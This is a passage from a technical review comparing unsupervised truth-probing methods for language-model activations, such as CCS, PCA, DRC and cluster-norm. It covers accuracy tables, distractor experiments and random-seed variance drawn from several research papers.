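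Schouten and Bloem tested the methods on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. Each cell below gives two accuracies, the first with activations read at the answer word and the second with activations read at the full stop after it. The CCS figures are medians over 30 seeds, and the last row is simple arithmetic.

| Dataset | CCS | TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 / 92 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
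| Spanish–English translation | 99 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 |
| Cities | 99 / 98 | 99 / 51 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| Amazon | 94 / 93 | 94 / 53 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 |
| IMDb | 87 / 88 | 87 / 87 | 87 / 89 | 87 / 88 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 / 93 | 82 / 86 | 84 / 89 | 86 / 90 |
| SNLI | 86 / 85 | 77 / 81 | 82 / 87 | 73 / 87 |
| COPA | 55 / 47 | 54 / 49 | 53 / 48 | 52 / 47 |
| RTE | 50 / 57 | 49 / 58 | 50 / 58 | 50 / 56 |
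| Mean | 84.0 / 83.6 | 82.2 / 68.9 | 83.0 / 83.9 | 82.1 / 83.7 |

At the answer word, the four means are within two points of each other. At the full stop, TPC is about 15 points behind because it fails on Comparisons, Cities and Amazon. A later principal component still contains the information for each of these datasets. The second component scores 97% on Cities and 92% on Amazon, and the fourth scores 94% on Comparisons. DRC does as well as CCS at the full stop without a sigmoid, a confidence loss or gradient descent. So CCS has a real advantage over TPC at the full stop, but dropping the variance terms from the PCA objective gives the same advantage.

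The eigenvalues also help diagnose a dataset. Each measures how much more the difference between the two texts in a pair varies along a direction than the texts do separately. One eigenvalue well above the rest suggests that the pairs differ in a single feature, as on Amazon. The eigenvalues are spread out on SNLI, and they are generally more spread out on datasets where CCS is less reliable.

On COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects, two eigenvalues stand out. Schouten and Bloem inspected the pairs with the most extreme projections onto the first eigenvector and found that it follows sentiment. In one example, a host serves dinner, and the two possible results are that his guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The second eigenvector predicts the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS seed at 68%. PCA's second component reaches 71%, so looking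 beyond the first direction helps here even without the new objective. But identifying the second direction as the right one still required human inspection or labels.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that once normalization has removed the trace of the answer word, the most salient remaining difference within the pairs may not be knowledge. They therefore sort the activations into clusters and normalize within each cluster. According to Schouten and Bloem, this improves both CCS and TPC in various settings, as one would expect if the two methods share the same weakness.

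### The midpoint-displacement loss

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, approach the same trade-off through the saturation of the sigmoid. Projections of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Projections of 6 and 4 are equally far apart, but they give 0.998 and 0.982, which are almost the same. To separate the probabilities, CCS therefore needs the two projections to be far apart and their midpoint to be near zero. The midpoint-displacement (MD) loss expresses this without a sigmoid:

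MD loss = (λ − 1) E[(X − Y)²] + λ E[(X + Y)²]

The direction must have length one, and the hyperparameter λ, a setting between 0 and 1, fixes the balance between the two aims. Multiplying out the squares gives:

MD loss = (2λ − 1)(E[X²] + E[Y²]) + 2E[XY]

Minimising this loss is the same as TPC when λ = 0 and the same as DRC when λ = ½. Above ½, the loss penalises large projections instead of rewarding them.

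Fry and colleagues looked for the λ that best reproduces CCS on five datasets, using activations from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and both the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA. In all 20 combinations, λ was between 0.90 and 0.99, though they searched only near the top of the range because their first experiments had always ended there. CCS therefore seems to put far more weight on keeping midpoints near zero than on separating the projections.

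This seems to conflict with Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence loss favours high variance. However, the MD loss fixes the length of the weight vector, whereas CCS can lengthen it to make up for small differences. Training set size also matters. With 600 training pairs and UnifiedQA's 1,024-dimensional activations, there are at least 424 mutually perpendicular directions along which X + Y is zero for every training pair. Even a small weight on separation then determines which of these directions is chosen.

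| Probe | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean cosine similarity with CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1 | 0.78 |
| MD, λ chosen to match CCS | 71.8 | 0.63 |
| MD, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6 | 0.38 |
| PCA | 73.1 | 0.17 |
| Random | 63.9 | 0.02 |
| Trained with labels | 86.7 | 0.36 |

The 0.78 comes from comparing CCS probes with each other, so an MD probe at 0.63 is not much further from a typical CCS probe than another CCS probe is. The third row's higher accuracy is less impressive because Fry and colleagues used training labels to choose λ. They also call the gain tentative in the published abstract.

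The best balance between size and consistency varies across the 20 combinations. The λ that gives the best accuracy is often close to 0 or 1, and in five combinations it is exactly 0, which makes the probe equivalent to PCA. On news topics with DeBERTa, PCA scores 82.5% and CCS 50.0%. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, PCA scores 76.8% and CCS 94.0%.

### Similar answers from different directions

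The cosine similarities also show that PCA and CCS usually find different directions, even when they give similar answers. On film reviews with DeBERTa, CCS scores 95.5% and PCA 95.0%, but the average cosine similarity between their directions is only 0.06, an angle of about 87 degrees.

Two probes can give the same answers even when their directions differ, because activations barely vary along many directions. For example, activations might have one coordinate that is +1 or −1 depending on truth and another that is only ever +0.01 or −0.01. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives projections of ±1, and one with weights (1, 10) gives ±0.9 or ±1.1. The projections always have the same sign, so the probes give the same answers, but the cosine similarity between their weights is only about 0.1.

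Roger found many such directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He ran CCS 20 times, forcing each new direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly. Burns replied that many planes should separate two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and that he cared more about whether the probes behave differently.

Comparing answers is therefore more informative than comparing angles. In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each 90% accurate, for example, would agree on 82% of questions. But real methods will agree more often simply because they tend to miss the same hard questions, so this result is only weak evidence that CCS and PCA are similar.

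### Any yes-or-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. For any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, however arbitrary, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives h as its answer and has zero loss, because the two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0. A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. If a probe disagrees with h on some questions, replacing both probabilities on those questions with one minus their value makes it agree, without changing a symmetric version of the loss. For example, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer but leaves this loss at 0.02. The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

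On a small training set, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of the questions. With one phrasing, 600 questions give only 1,200 texts, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's activations, so some set of weights will usually bring the loss near zero. Burns and colleagues used nine phrasings on average, which would give about 10,800 texts, and a near-zero loss is then no longer guaranteed. On new questions, the probe can track a feature only if the activations carry it. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found truth, and loss on new questions is a better test.

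### High test loss and high accuracy

Roger ran this test on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a labelled probe scored at least 90%. The loss on test questions sometimes exceeded 0.20, the loss of a constant guess, even though the same probes classified well. He concluded that they had badly overfitted the training data. On new questions they often rated both answers as true or both as false.

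A probe with a high loss can still choose correctly, because it only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90. The consistency loss is 0.85² = 0.72 and the confidence loss is 0.90² = 0.81, for a total of 1.53. Removing the slight regularization used in the original training made the test loss much worse but lowered accuracy only somewhat.

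The confidence of CCS's outputs is not a reliable guide to their accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Fry and colleagues found that CCS was much more confident on UnifiedQA's encoder than on its decoder, even though it was 52% accurate on the encoder and 98% accurate on the decoder. They suggest no longer treating the outputs as probabilities.

In the comments on Roger's post, Burns agreed that the loss was interesting but considered accuracy quite a bit more important. He described CCS as an unsupervised clustering method meant mainly to find accurate clusters. He also saw little need to separate training from test questions, because a method without labels can always train on the questions one wants answered. Another commenter objected that most papers on unsupervised learning do use a test set, and that the gap Roger found was a good reason to do so.

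Burns's reply is reasonable if the aim is to sort questions correctly, since a probe with a poor loss can still do that. But if CCS is a clustering method, we should prefer it to PCA or k-means only if it is more accurate, even though its objective comes from logic.

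## Do other research groups find the same ranking?

CCS led TPC by one or two points in the original paper. A year later, a team at Google DeepMind made the same comparison on a much larger model, Chinchilla-70B, and found that TPC and k-means did as well as CCS or better.

### Ordinary prompts

Farquhar and colleagues tested T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL and Chinchilla. The original study also used T5-11B, so the two sets of results can be compared. T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and, unlike the T5 models, has only a decoder. The researchers took activations from the encoder's output in the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

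They kept three of the original ten datasets: IMDb film reviews, BoolQ yes-or-no questions and DBpedia topics. They dropped the others for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them, so the choice of data should, if anything, favour the unsupervised methods.

At layer 30 of Chinchilla, PCA and k-means were accurate and varied less between seeds than CCS. Across the layers tested, they were generally as good as CCS or better. Farquhar and colleagues take this as evidence that the success of unsupervised probes on contrast pairs has little to do with the consistency rule.

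Two parts of the design put CCS at a disadvantage. The researchers report every seed, so they compare PCA with a typical CCS run, not the run with the lowest loss. They also use one phrasing per dataset, so their results can't show CCS's lower sensitivity to wording. In a separate check, training on several phrasings had no major effect on accuracy. Training on a single phrasing was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the models and slightly better on IMDb for Chinchilla.

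On DBpedia with T5-11B, a labelled probe solves the task, so the activations contain the answer, but every unsupervised method, including CCS, scores near chance. The answer may not be prominent enough for these methods to find. If the CCS rule about negation could pick out truth where variance can't, CCS should have outperformed the other unsupervised methods here.

### How often do CCS and PCA give the same answer?

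Two methods can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore checked whether CCS and PCA agree more often than independent methods would, and found that they do for every combination of model and dataset.

Suppose CCS answers 90% of questions correctly and PCA 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Each question has only two possible answers, so the methods also agree when both are wrong, and the expected agreement is 74%. Actual agreement could range from 70%, if the two methods never miss the same question, to 90%, if PCA misses every question that CCS misses.

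The researchers averaged the agreement over ten CCS seeds. They left k-means out of this test because it had performed so much like PCA in all their experiments.

Two methods can agree more often than independence predicts just because both get the easy questions right, though. Suppose that 80% of a set of two-choice questions are easy and both methods get all of them right, while each guesses independently at random on the other 20%. Each method is then 90% accurate. They agree on all the easy questions and half of the hard ones, which makes 90%, but the formula for independent methods predicts only 82%. It would be more informative to compare the agreement between CCS and PCA with the agreement between two CCS runs with different seeds, or between CCS and a labelled probe of similar accuracy.

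Farquhar and colleagues say PCA ignores the consistency of knowledge entirely, and they interpret the agreement as support for Emmons's view that the consistency condition contributes little. But maximising variance already rewards opposite projections, so high agreement could also mean that PCA gets most of the benefit of consistency without a special loss. Under either interpretation, the explicit loss adds little on ordinary prompts.

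### How can a word in both texts mislead a probe?

The researchers then altered the prompts to add another feature the probes could detect. In the simplest version, they ended a random half of the prompts with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". Both texts in a contrast pair get the same word, so one might expect its effect to cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other.

The effect of a word such as "Banana" or "Shed" in the prompt doesn't cancel if the model also represents combinations of features, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues explain in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. For a film review, let s be +1 if the text ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative", and let w be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". A coordinate that holds only w has the same value in both texts, so it disappears from the difference. But a coordinate that holds the product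 s·w is w in one text and −w in the other, so the difference is 2w, which reveals the word. Normalization doesn't help, because half of the prompts have each word, so the average of s·w in each group is already zero.

The probe can pick up the correct answer in the same way. If r is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, a text is true when s·r is +1. The products s·r and s·w both take opposite values within every pair, so both satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. Laurito and colleagues cite a 2024 post by Samuel Marks as evidence that models represent such combinations, even for seemingly arbitrary pairs of features.

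### Where the methods differ

In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduce a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then insert a randomly chosen opinion from her about each review. In a third, Alice never states an opinion about the text in question. The prompt contains some earlier examples with her answers and an explanation that she always gets the topic wrong when it is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The table shows the results on Chinchilla.

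| Altered prompt | PCA and k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|
| Random word, IMDb | Follow the word | Many seeds follow the word |
| Random word, DBpedia | Do well on the correct answer | Some seeds find the correct answer, others the word |
| Alice's stated opinion, IMDb | Follow Alice | Follows Alice |
| Alice's dislike of companies, DBpedia | Mostly stay correct on companies | Almost half of seeds follow Alice on companies |

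With the random word on IMDb, all the unsupervised methods fall to 50% accuracy on the review's sentiment. With Alice's stated opinion, they predict her view and largely miss the sentiment at every layer of Chinchilla that the researchers tried. T5-FLAN-XXL is more resistant. A single mention of her opinion had too little effect on it, so the researchers used five. They also caution that the probes may only detect whether the answer word matches the word Alice used, which is the product s·w with w as her opinion, rather than track her opinion itself.

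These failures are evidence against the idea that a logical constraint can single out truth, because CCS failed where PCA did despite having such a constraint. PCA failed just as badly, so the failures don't show that it is the better method.

On DBpedia with the random words added, PCA gets the answers right because the correct answer lies along the top principal component of the difference vectors and the random word along the second. CCS sometimes picks out the random word instead, as one would expect if its starting weights can decide between two consistent features. CCS depends less on variance than PCA does, which helped it in Schouten and Bloem's full-stop test but lowers its accuracy here.

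The experiment on companies shows this more clearly. Half of the texts are about companies and half about the other thirteen topics. A probe that matches Alice's answers is wrong on companies and right on everything else, so its overall accuracy of about 50% would look like an ordinary failure. Farquhar and colleagues therefore report the two halves separately and choose the sign using only the other topics. Nearly half of the CCS probes were accurate on the other topics but matched Alice's answer on companies. PCA and k-means were mostly correct on both.

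The activations form four clusters, and a probe could split them by topic or by Alice's opinion. All the methods did well on T5-FLAN-XXL, but the researchers attributed this mostly to luck, because the most prominent direction happened to be the correct answer and not the difference between companies and other topics. PCA's success here is therefore not good evidence that it recognises truth.

Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes stayed accurate on companies, a few fell to chance, and none consistently gave Alice's answer. TPC scored 100% on both companies and other topics. Laurito and colleagues think the most likely reason is size, because Mistral has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may not represent Alice's opinion as clearly. But when they prompted Mistral for the answer, adding Alice's bias to the prompt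 cut its accuracy on companies from 96% to 39%. So her opinion does affect Mistral's answers, and it may just not be prominent at the layer and token they used.

### Does the normalization matter more than the method?

Cluster-norm changes the normalization to remove such distractors. It first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. In the example, this cancels s·r and s·w but keeps w, because the word is the same in both texts. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pairs by these averages, ideally into one "Banana" cluster and one "Shed" cluster. Finally, the method normalizes the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster. In the "Banana" cluster w is always +1, so s·w is constant among the texts that end in "positive", and subtracting their mean removes it. The correct answer remains as long as the cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews.

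Laurito and colleagues tested this on layer 24 of Mistral-7B, using 70% of the data for training. They applied cluster-norm only during training and used the standard normalization on test questions, because they wanted probes that also work on data outside the original clusters. The CCS figures are averages over 50 runs, and all scores are percentages.

| Dataset and prompt | TPC, standard | TPC, cluster-norm | CCS, standard | CCS, cluster-norm |
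|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random words | 51 | 81 | 53 | 77 |
| IMDb, Alice's stated opinion | 68 | 69 | 56 | 77 |
| CommonClaim, default | 66 | 66 | 66 | 65 |
| CommonClaim, literal | 79 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| CommonClaim, professor | 79 | 79 | 76 | 76 |

With random words, normalization matters far more than the choice of method. The new normalization adds 30 points to TPC and 24 to CCS, while the two methods are never more than four points apart. Switching from TPC to CCS with the old normalization would have gained two points.

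In the test with Alice's stated opinion, cluster-norm raises CCS by 21 points but TPC by only one. TPC is 12 points ahead of CCS with the standard normalization and eight points behind with cluster-norm, so the ranking depends on which normalization is used. It isn't obvious why TPC gains so little, because if cluster-norm had simply removed Alice's opinion from the difference vectors, TPC should have gained more.

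CommonClaim is a set of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions. Its prompts contain no planted distractor. Normalization changes no score on this dataset by more than a point, and the choice of method has a larger effect.

The gain from cluster-norm on the altered prompts is fairly consistent across six models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, although it is smaller for Alice's opinion than for random words. Phi-2's probes, however, did worse with cluster-norm when Alice gave her opinion. The method can also remove the correct answer along with the distractor. This happens if every review in a cluster is favourable, because the correct answer is then constant within each group. Laurito and colleagues allow clusters of as few as five pairs. If favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common and fall into clusters at random, one in sixteen clusters of that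 size would contain only one kind.

### Changing the instructions

A planted word is artificial, but anyone who uses these methods has to choose a prompt. Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt asks whether a given answer is true or false. The literal prompt adds an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The professor prompt attributes the same instruction to a Professor Smith. They copied the wording from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid tuning it towards a particular result.

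On Chinchilla, both longer versions gave higher accuracy than the default, and the difference was largest for PCA and k-means. This fits the original study, where TPC's accuracy varied more between phrasings than CCS's did. The pattern was less clear on the other two models, and most scores on T5-11B were close to chance.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, but CCS accuracy on TruthfulQA varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. They also thought many of the questions were ambiguous, so they relied on CommonClaim instead. With the standard normalization, the literal version of the prompt raises TPC accuracy from 66% to 79% and CCS accuracy from 66% to 73%. A labelled probe scores 81% with all three versions, so the information was also available with the default prompt, and the longer instructions only made it easier to find without labels.

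So the CCS objective does seem to make accuracy depend a little less on the prompt's wording. But this is no advantage on CommonClaim, where TPC's accuracy varies more because it gains more from a good prompt. TPC ties with CCS on the worst prompt and beats it on the other two.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude more broadly that a principled loss doesn't make the resulting classifier principled if an arbitrary choice of prompt changes its accuracy so much. This is a fair criticism of CCS, and it applies at least as strongly to PCA, although PCA was never presented as a definition of truth.

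### Newer models and the threshold

Emmons suspected that TPC's only fault is a misplaced threshold. K-means offers some indirect evidence on this, because its boundary need not lie at zero. It performed about as well as PCA in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so adjusting the threshold seems to have helped little, although their datasets were balanced, which left little room for improvement.

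Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared CCS, PCA, random probes and several other methods on Llama 3.1, mostly the 8-billion-parameter version. They scored each question by the difference between its two projections and chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, a measure that does not depend on a classification threshold.

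One of their experiments varies the share of correct solutions in a training set of school maths problems. If all the solutions are correct, every text that ends in the affirmative answer is true, so normalization should remove information about truth along with the answer word. CCS and PCA both do much worse then than with balanced data. The same should happen if all the solutions are incorrect, but both methods do at least as well as with balanced data, which surprised the researchers. The explanation apparently applies to both methods, which points to their shared preparation rather than the CCS loss.

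They also looked at distractors that are less artificial than "Banana". On a set of statements by politicians, they asked whether each statement was factually correct. Both CCS and PCA gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only methods that combined the scores of more than a hundred principal components avoided this. This partly supports Emmons's practical argument for PCA, which is that it easily provides several directions.

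Cluster-norm had succeeded earlier, but when Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to the maths problems, it gave neither CCS nor PCA an appreciable improvement over the standard normalization. The professor states a number that agrees with one of two proposed solutions. Perhaps this doesn't divide the averaged activations into clusters as neatly as Alice's "positive" and "negative" do.

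These results do not fully settle Emmons's question. The parallel results under AUROC suggest that CCS and PCA find directions of similar quality, but a direct test would score the same probes both by AUROC and by accuracy at a threshold of zero. On Chinchilla, CCS did not outperform PCA, even though only CCS had a bias term.

The choice of layer complicates all of these comparisons. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on the unaltered maths problems. Choosing the layer this way requires labels and gives CCS an advantage over PCA. The advantage could be large, because CCS works at some layers and not at others. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used CCS to separate harmful from safe statements at every layer of 16 models. It reached 75% accuracy at 28% of layers in models with at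 least two billion parameters, but at only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Their study evaluates the models and does not rank CCS against PCA.

Laurito and colleagues also chose their main layer after preliminary experiments showed where probes were most accurate, but they report results at three other depths too. Farquhar and colleagues used layer 30 of Chinchilla throughout and then checked other layers. Their finding that PCA and k-means match or beat CCS is therefore the least likely to depend on a layer that happened to suit one method.

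## How much does the random seed change the result?

Two runs of CCS on the same activations can produce different probes, because the loss has several low points and the random starting weights can determine which one training reaches. Some probes may differ only in which group they label "true", which is harmless because the sign choice removes that difference. But other low points can correspond to different features of the text.

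K-means starts from random centres, so changing the seed can change how it splits the data. It may also swap the names of the two groups, but this doesn't matter because the split is the same. Exact PCA finds the same top component every time, apart from its sign, unless two components tie for the highest variance.

Farquhar and colleagues start CCS from random weight vectors of about the same length as those of Burns and colleagues, and also train for 1,000 passes through the data. But they use a learning rate of 0.001 for Chinchilla, a tenth of the original value, and set weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each step, to 0. The original code used the default weight decay of 0.01, according to *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. At a learning rate of 0.01 and one step per pass, this default shrinks a weight by only about 10% over training. Removing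 it still made Roger's test loss much worse, so some of the spread that Farquhar and colleagues report could come from this setting.

### Two ways of reporting the runs

Burns and colleagues run CCS ten times and report only the run with the lowest loss, which estimates the accuracy a user would get by following the full procedure. Farquhar and colleagues report all 50 runs of every method, which shows how reliable a single run is.

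When the prompt contains a distractor, the CCS accuracies that Farquhar and colleagues report are often bimodal. When they add random words to film reviews, a substantial number of seeds on Chinchilla produce CCS probes that identify the word with 100% accuracy, while others do not. T5-FLAN-XXL resists this distractor better, but its CCS results are also bimodal, and some seeds produce probes that learn the word. The CCS probes also split nearly evenly into two groups in the experiment on Alice's dislike of companies. Within each experiment, the probes differ only in their starting weights.

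An average over seeds can hide such a split. If half the probes classify every company correctly and the other half classify every company incorrectly, the mean accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, even though no single probe performs at that level.

A narrow spread across seeds doesn't show that a method has found the truth. When Alice states her opinion outright, the two humps disappear on Chinchilla because CCS now follows her consistently. In the experiment on companies, CCS on T5-11B scores about 60% on the other topics and much better on companies, with or without Alice's bias. Farquhar and colleagues think the probe has mostly learned whether a text is about a company. PCA and k-means give similar results that vary less between seeds, but they are no more accurate here.

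### What does keeping the best of ten runs do?

If half of all runs find truth and half find one other feature, the chance that ten runs all find the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%. The other 99.8% of the time, both features turn up, and the user gets whichever one has the lowest loss.

The table below gives the chance that the selected run follows truth. The second and third columns assume that every run on one feature has a lower loss than every run on the other.

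| Share of runs that find truth | Truth has the lower loss | The other feature has the lower loss | Loss is unrelated to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | under 0.01% | 5% |
| 30% | 97% | under 0.01% | 30% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% | 90% |

Selecting the run with the lowest loss can therefore make an unreliable method look stable. If the runs split evenly between two features, repeating the whole procedure would give the same feature almost every time, but it could be the wrong one. This is likely if the wrong feature has the larger projections, because its runs will then usually have the lower loss.

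The most direct test would compare the loss and accuracy of many seeds on the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues' plots show how accuracy varies but not each seed's loss, so we can't tell which hump contains the seed that the original rule would have selected. The less direct evidence isn't encouraging. Roger's accurate probes sometimes had a high test loss, and on BoolQ, Fry and colleagues found CCS more confident on the activations where it was less accurate. But these results compare losses with a fixed benchmark or between different activations, so loss might still be a useful guide when choosing between seeds on the same activations.

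Selecting a seed by its loss is safer for labelled probes than for CCS. A low validation loss means that a labelled probe fits the correct labels, but a low CCS loss doesn't show which feature the probe has learned, and different seeds can learn different features. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports results for labelled probes of several designs, each trained with 100 seeds. The seed with the lowest validation loss had a lower test loss than the median seed, by 0.008 on average and 0.003 at the median. The choice of design mattered much more. The best design had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a simple linear probe.

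### Do different seeds find the same direction?

Roger ran CCS with ten seeds on single datasets and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions. He concluded that CCS always finds roughly the same direction, at least where it is accurate, as it was with UnifiedQA and with GPT-J on film reviews. He considers even a similarity of 0.4 quite high in spaces with 1,024 or 4,096 dimensions.

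A cosine similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, because two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero in 1,024 dimensions and within about 0.016 in 4,096. But it still means an angle of 66 degrees. Fry and colleagues' average of 0.78 between CCS probes corresponds to about 39 degrees.

Such angles can arise even when every seed learns the same feature. If the training activations have no component along some direction, plain gradient descent never changes the weights along it, so the final probe keeps that part of its random start. The optimizer used for CCS rescales the step for each weight, so this is only roughly true in practice. Suppose two probes learn the same component of length 1, and each also keeps a leftover of length 1 from its random start, with the two leftovers perpendicular. The probes then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 but give identical answers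 on the training questions. On new questions, the leftovers can make their answers differ.

### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger found many good directions by training 20 perpendicular probes, an idea he credits to Nora Belrose. When he trained them on all the datasets combined, accuracy on UnifiedQA fell only from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

Roger concluded that CCS finds only one of many truth-like directions. Burns had suggested that a model might have few such features, so a few extra bits of information would identify the one matching the model's beliefs. Roger replied that combinations of the 20 directions are often good candidates too. Including or leaving out each direction already gives 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so choosing between them would take at least 20 bits.

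In the comments, Burns agreed that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction and said he had never claimed it did. But he doubted that the 20 probes represent 20 different features, since many planes can separate the same two clusters.

An example from the same discussion shows that perpendicular directions need not use different information. In 20 dimensions, all true examples are at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate is a perfect classifier by itself, so there are 20 mutually perpendicular probes that always give the same answers.

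Roger also subtracted the mean activation of false statements from that of true ones and removed the resulting direction from the data. Both CCS and labelled probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. Burns thought this suggested that there is functionally only one truth-like feature. But the experiment doesn't rule out several, because another commenter built an artificial dataset with two separate dimensions that each predicted the label, and removing the difference in means left no good linear classifier there either.

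Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of questions, so accuracy alone doesn't show how much the seed changes a probe's answers. Measuring that would require comparing the probes' individual answers, ideally on harder questions too. Probes that agree on film reviews may still disagree on questions that people can't check, which are the ones CCS is meant for.

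Burns also suggested using CCS to sort the examples into two groups, then taking the difference between the group means as a new direction. Two seeds that sort the examples identically would then give the same direction, apart from its sign. This wouldn't remove differences in how seeds sort the examples.

### How much does accuracy vary without a planted distractor?

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b with 30 seeds for each of nine datasets. On five datasets, the best and worst seeds differ in accuracy by at most two percentage points, whether CCS used the activation at the answer word or at the full stop after it. Accuracy varies more on the other four, as the table shows. The CCS columns give the lowest, median and highest accuracy across the seeds.

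| Dataset | CCS, answer word | CCS, full stop | TPC, answer word / full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 84 / 86 / 87 | 48 / 93 / 94 | 82 / 86 |
| SNLI | 49 / 86 / 90 | 81 / 85 / 93 | 77 / 81 |
| COPA | 51 / 55 / 68 | 47 / 47 / 52 | 54 / 49 |
| RTE | 46 / 50 / 61 | 45 / 57 / 68 | 49 / 58 |

On EntailmentBank at the full stop, the median CCS run beats TPC by seven points, but the worst run is 38 points behind. Someone who trains CCS only once therefore risks a result far below TPC's. Training several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss helps only if low loss goes with high accuracy. The highest score among these 30 runs is the most that any selection rule could have achieved. On COPA at the answer word, it is 13 points above the median.

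However, the seed doesn't explain all the differences between CCS and TPC. On the three datasets where TPC fails at the full stop, even the worst CCS seed scores at least 36 points higher.

Some of the CCS scores are below 50%, which is possible because Schouten and Bloem, unlike Burns and colleagues, did not choose each probe's sign to maximise accuracy on the test questions. If they had, a score of 46% would have been 54%, and the ranges for the hardest datasets would have been narrower.

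The frequency of bad runs is also uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives a mean of 87% and a standard deviation of 7 points for film reviews at the full stop, but the range in the comparison with TPC is only 87% to 89%. These figures can't describe the same 30 runs. A single failure could explain the larger spread, since 29 runs at 88% and one at 50% have a mean of 86.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Another batch of 30 could easily have no such failure.

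Combining the two CCS loss terms seems to make the method more stable on the five datasets where Schouten and Bloem tested whether the combination caused its instability. The standard deviation over seeds rounds to zero with the full loss, but it reaches 9 points with the confidence loss alone and ranges from 6 to 14 points with the consistency loss alone.

### What an exact solution removes

The eigenproblem methods, DRC and RRC, need no starting weights, learning rate or rule for choosing between runs. Where CCS accuracy varies between seeds, theirs falls within the CCS range, so they perform more like an ordinary CCS run than the best one.

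An exact solution can still find the wrong feature. On COPA, DRC finds sentiment every time, while CCS can do better with a lucky seed. EleutherAI's VINC-S probe also has an exact solution, and it adds a requirement that paraphrases of a statement get similar scores. This requirement may exclude features that depend on wording, but it would not exclude the sentiment feature that misleads DRC on COPA, because a paraphrase usually keeps the sentiment of the original.

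The result still depends on the sample of questions. If the two leading eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can reverse their order and change which feature the method selects. PCA has the same weakness when two components have similar variance. But an exact method shows the competing directions and their eigenvalues in one calculation, whereas a single CCS run gives one direction and no sign that another seed would have found a different one.

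## How did the choice of data, models and scoring shape the first results?

Burns and colleagues chose the questions, models and scoring rule, all of which affect a probe's measured accuracy whatever the random seed. Some choices could raise the accuracy of every method that uses contrast pairs, which would make unsupervised probing look better than it is without changing how the methods rank. Others could help CCS more than PCA or clustering, which would explain part of its small lead. Most of the choices seem to have raised the accuracy of all the methods together, and one may have hidden an advantage of CCS.

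### Ten familiar tasks

Four of the ten datasets involve classifying the sentiment of a review (IMDB and Amazon) or the topic of a text (AG News and DBpedia). Both tasks are easy for language models. This helps methods without labels, which can find the right answer only if it is prominent. Burns and colleagues suspect that right and wrong answers differ especially strongly in the activations for tasks like Amazon reviews. When they trained CCS only on Amazon reviews and tested it on other datasets, it averaged 71.8%, 0.6 points more than when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. The probe had therefore learned more than a quirk of Amazon reviews, but the result also suggests that easy training data can matter more than data from the task itself.

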